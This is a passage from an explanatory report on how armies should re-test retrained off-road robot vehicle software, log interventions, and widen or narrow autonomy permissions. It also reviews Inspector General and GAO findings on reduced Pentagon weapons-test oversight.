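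| Earlier test | After retraining the terrain network |
|---|---|
| Brakes, steering and emergency stop | Still holds, unless the vehicle or load has changed |
| Boundary checks in separate software | Still holds, after a short check of the data they receive |
| Rollover limit | Formula still holds, but the slope estimates need new tests |
| Detecting people, wire and ditches | Repeat, including hazards the old version could detect |
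| Asking for help | Repeat, because it depends on the network's estimates |
| Distance without interventions | Starts again |

Tests on the old hazards need repeating because a network can get worse at one task while learning another. After training on snow, for example, it may be worse at spotting puddles.

Engineers can save time by replaying recorded drives through the new network overnight and examining every place where its output differs from the old one's. If the outputs rarely differ, the distance driven with the old network still counts as some evidence for the new one. But a recording can't show what would have happened if the vehicle had steered differently. Replay could justify letting the new version drive slowly with an operator watching, but it should get full permissions only after real driving.

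Moving unchanged software to a different vehicle raises the same question. DARPA says its software can go on any vehicle with suitable sensors. The Pentagon guide warns against assuming that a component that was safe in one system will be safe in another. It cites the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. Software reused from Ariane 4, needed only on the launch pad, produced an error when a number was too large for the space assigned to it. The flight computer read the error message as flight data and swung the nozzles fully over. Off-road software that assumes the old vehicle's width or braking could fail just as suddenly on a new one.

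The Army re-tested its follower trucks one software version at a time. At Camp Grayling in Michigan, engineers ran shake-out tests to check that new developments worked safely, according to the U.S. Army's *New autonomous technologies at Camp Grayling greatly reduce risks*. Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* reports that version 2.0 of the software was then due for safety testing by the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Testing each version this way suits software that changes once a year but would be too slow for daily updates.

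The Army later wound down its own development of the kits in favour of commercial ones, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. A company may update its software whenever it likes unless the contract forbids it, so the contract should let the army see what has changed, refuse an update and go back to the previous version.

The engineer who trained a new version should not be the person who approves it. The guide leaves deviations from its recommendations to the "appropriate risk acceptance authority", the official responsible for accepting that level of risk, and the same arrangement would suit retraining. An independent tester would report which tests the new version has passed, and the official who accepted the old version's risks would decide whether to accept the new one's. A field commander could be allowed to try a partly tested version on an empty robot and an empty route, but should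 not be allowed to try it in a village.

Retraining matters more where commanders rely on limits set in advance, as British policy allows, because a limit set for one version of the software may not suit the next. If the retrained version reliably recognises people only up to 7 m away instead of 10 m, the speed limit should fall from 28 to 23 km/h, and the commander who set the old limit needs to know about the change.

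### What to log and when to change permissions

For every intervention, request and unexpected halt, the log should record the time, place, speed and load, the versions of the software and map, what the vehicle was about to do and what the person did instead. The versions matter because the guide warns that a vehicle which keeps learning on its own can start to behave differently from others of the same type.

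Complete sensor data is too bulky to send. RACER's vehicles collected 4 terabytes an hour. At that rate, the minute of data around one event is 67 gigabytes, which would take about 20 months to send over a 10-kilobit-per-second link. The vehicle can store that minute on board and send a one-kilobyte summary in less than a second, so the summary survives if a drone destroys the vehicle.

Some events, such as failing to stop for a person, crossing a boundary without approval or driving past a decision point, should narrow a vehicle's permissions the first time they happen. Every vehicle running the same version should lose the relevant permission until someone finds the cause.

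For ordinary interventions, the rate matters more. If a vehicle is expected to need one every 1,500 km on average, it has an 18% chance of at least one in any 300 km, so a single intervention is weak evidence of a problem. The chance of two or more is under 2%, so two are a good reason to lower the speed or put an observer back. A unit that checks every 300 km has a 30% chance of doing this needlessly at least once in 6,000 km. That is acceptable because a false alarm leads to a few days of closer supervision.

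Changes outside the vehicle itself can also justify tighter limits before anything goes wrong. Heavier cargo, the first snow or a new enemy tactic puts the vehicle in conditions it wasn't tested in. Signs that the operator has begun approving requests without checking them are another reason to tighten the limits.

An army should require stronger evidence to widen a vehicle's permissions than to narrow them. That evidence should include how far the current software version has driven without problems on similar ground, and the cases where operators and the software disagreed. Suppose a vehicle has needed an operator's decision at 500 patches of soft ground. Operators changed its plan 20 times, and later inspection of the ground showed that only four of those changes helped. The army could reasonably stop requiring a decision on soft ground, at least in that season.

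A hundred safe bridge crossings with a person's approval are much weaker evidence. Engineers had checked those bridges, and operators may have turned the vehicle away from the bad ones. The record shows that the system works when people are involved, but it is almost no evidence of how the software would choose alone.

### Whether the Pentagon follows its own rules

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (November 2024) found that the Pentagon's central AI office was overdue on part of its governance work. Recommendations from that evaluation were still open in mid-2026. The DoW (Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary name since 2025) Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, a memo dated 29 June 2026, announced a review of the status of these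 recommendations and those from four other reports. The memo contains no findings.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports another Inspector General audit, which found that the same office had not put in place several required controls on Advana, the department's main data platform. Advana gathers data from 437 systems and doesn't drive vehicles, so the audit is evidence only about the office's habits.

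The findings on weapons testing are more worrying for ground robots. The Pentagon's operational test office independently judges whether weapons work before troops get them. It received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But in May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts.

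The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Some of the remaining staff had to judge weapons outside their expertise, and a halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO they feared the military services could use the fast-track route to avoid some testing requirements. Six months earlier, GAO had concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the department needed to update its test policies.

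These reports cover offices and procedures, and don't establish whether any particular vehicle met the rules. A written rule also doesn't guarantee a test. According to the Pentagon's own safety guide, many uncrewed systems began as prototypes and reached troops quickly because they were useful, without an effective safety programme. The robots at GroundBreaker 1 were to move from demonstration to prototype contract in a similarly quick way. An unarmed supply robot bought that way may never appear on the test office's list. If it doesn't, the unit that receives it should ask the maker for the intervention log before letting the robot drive itself.
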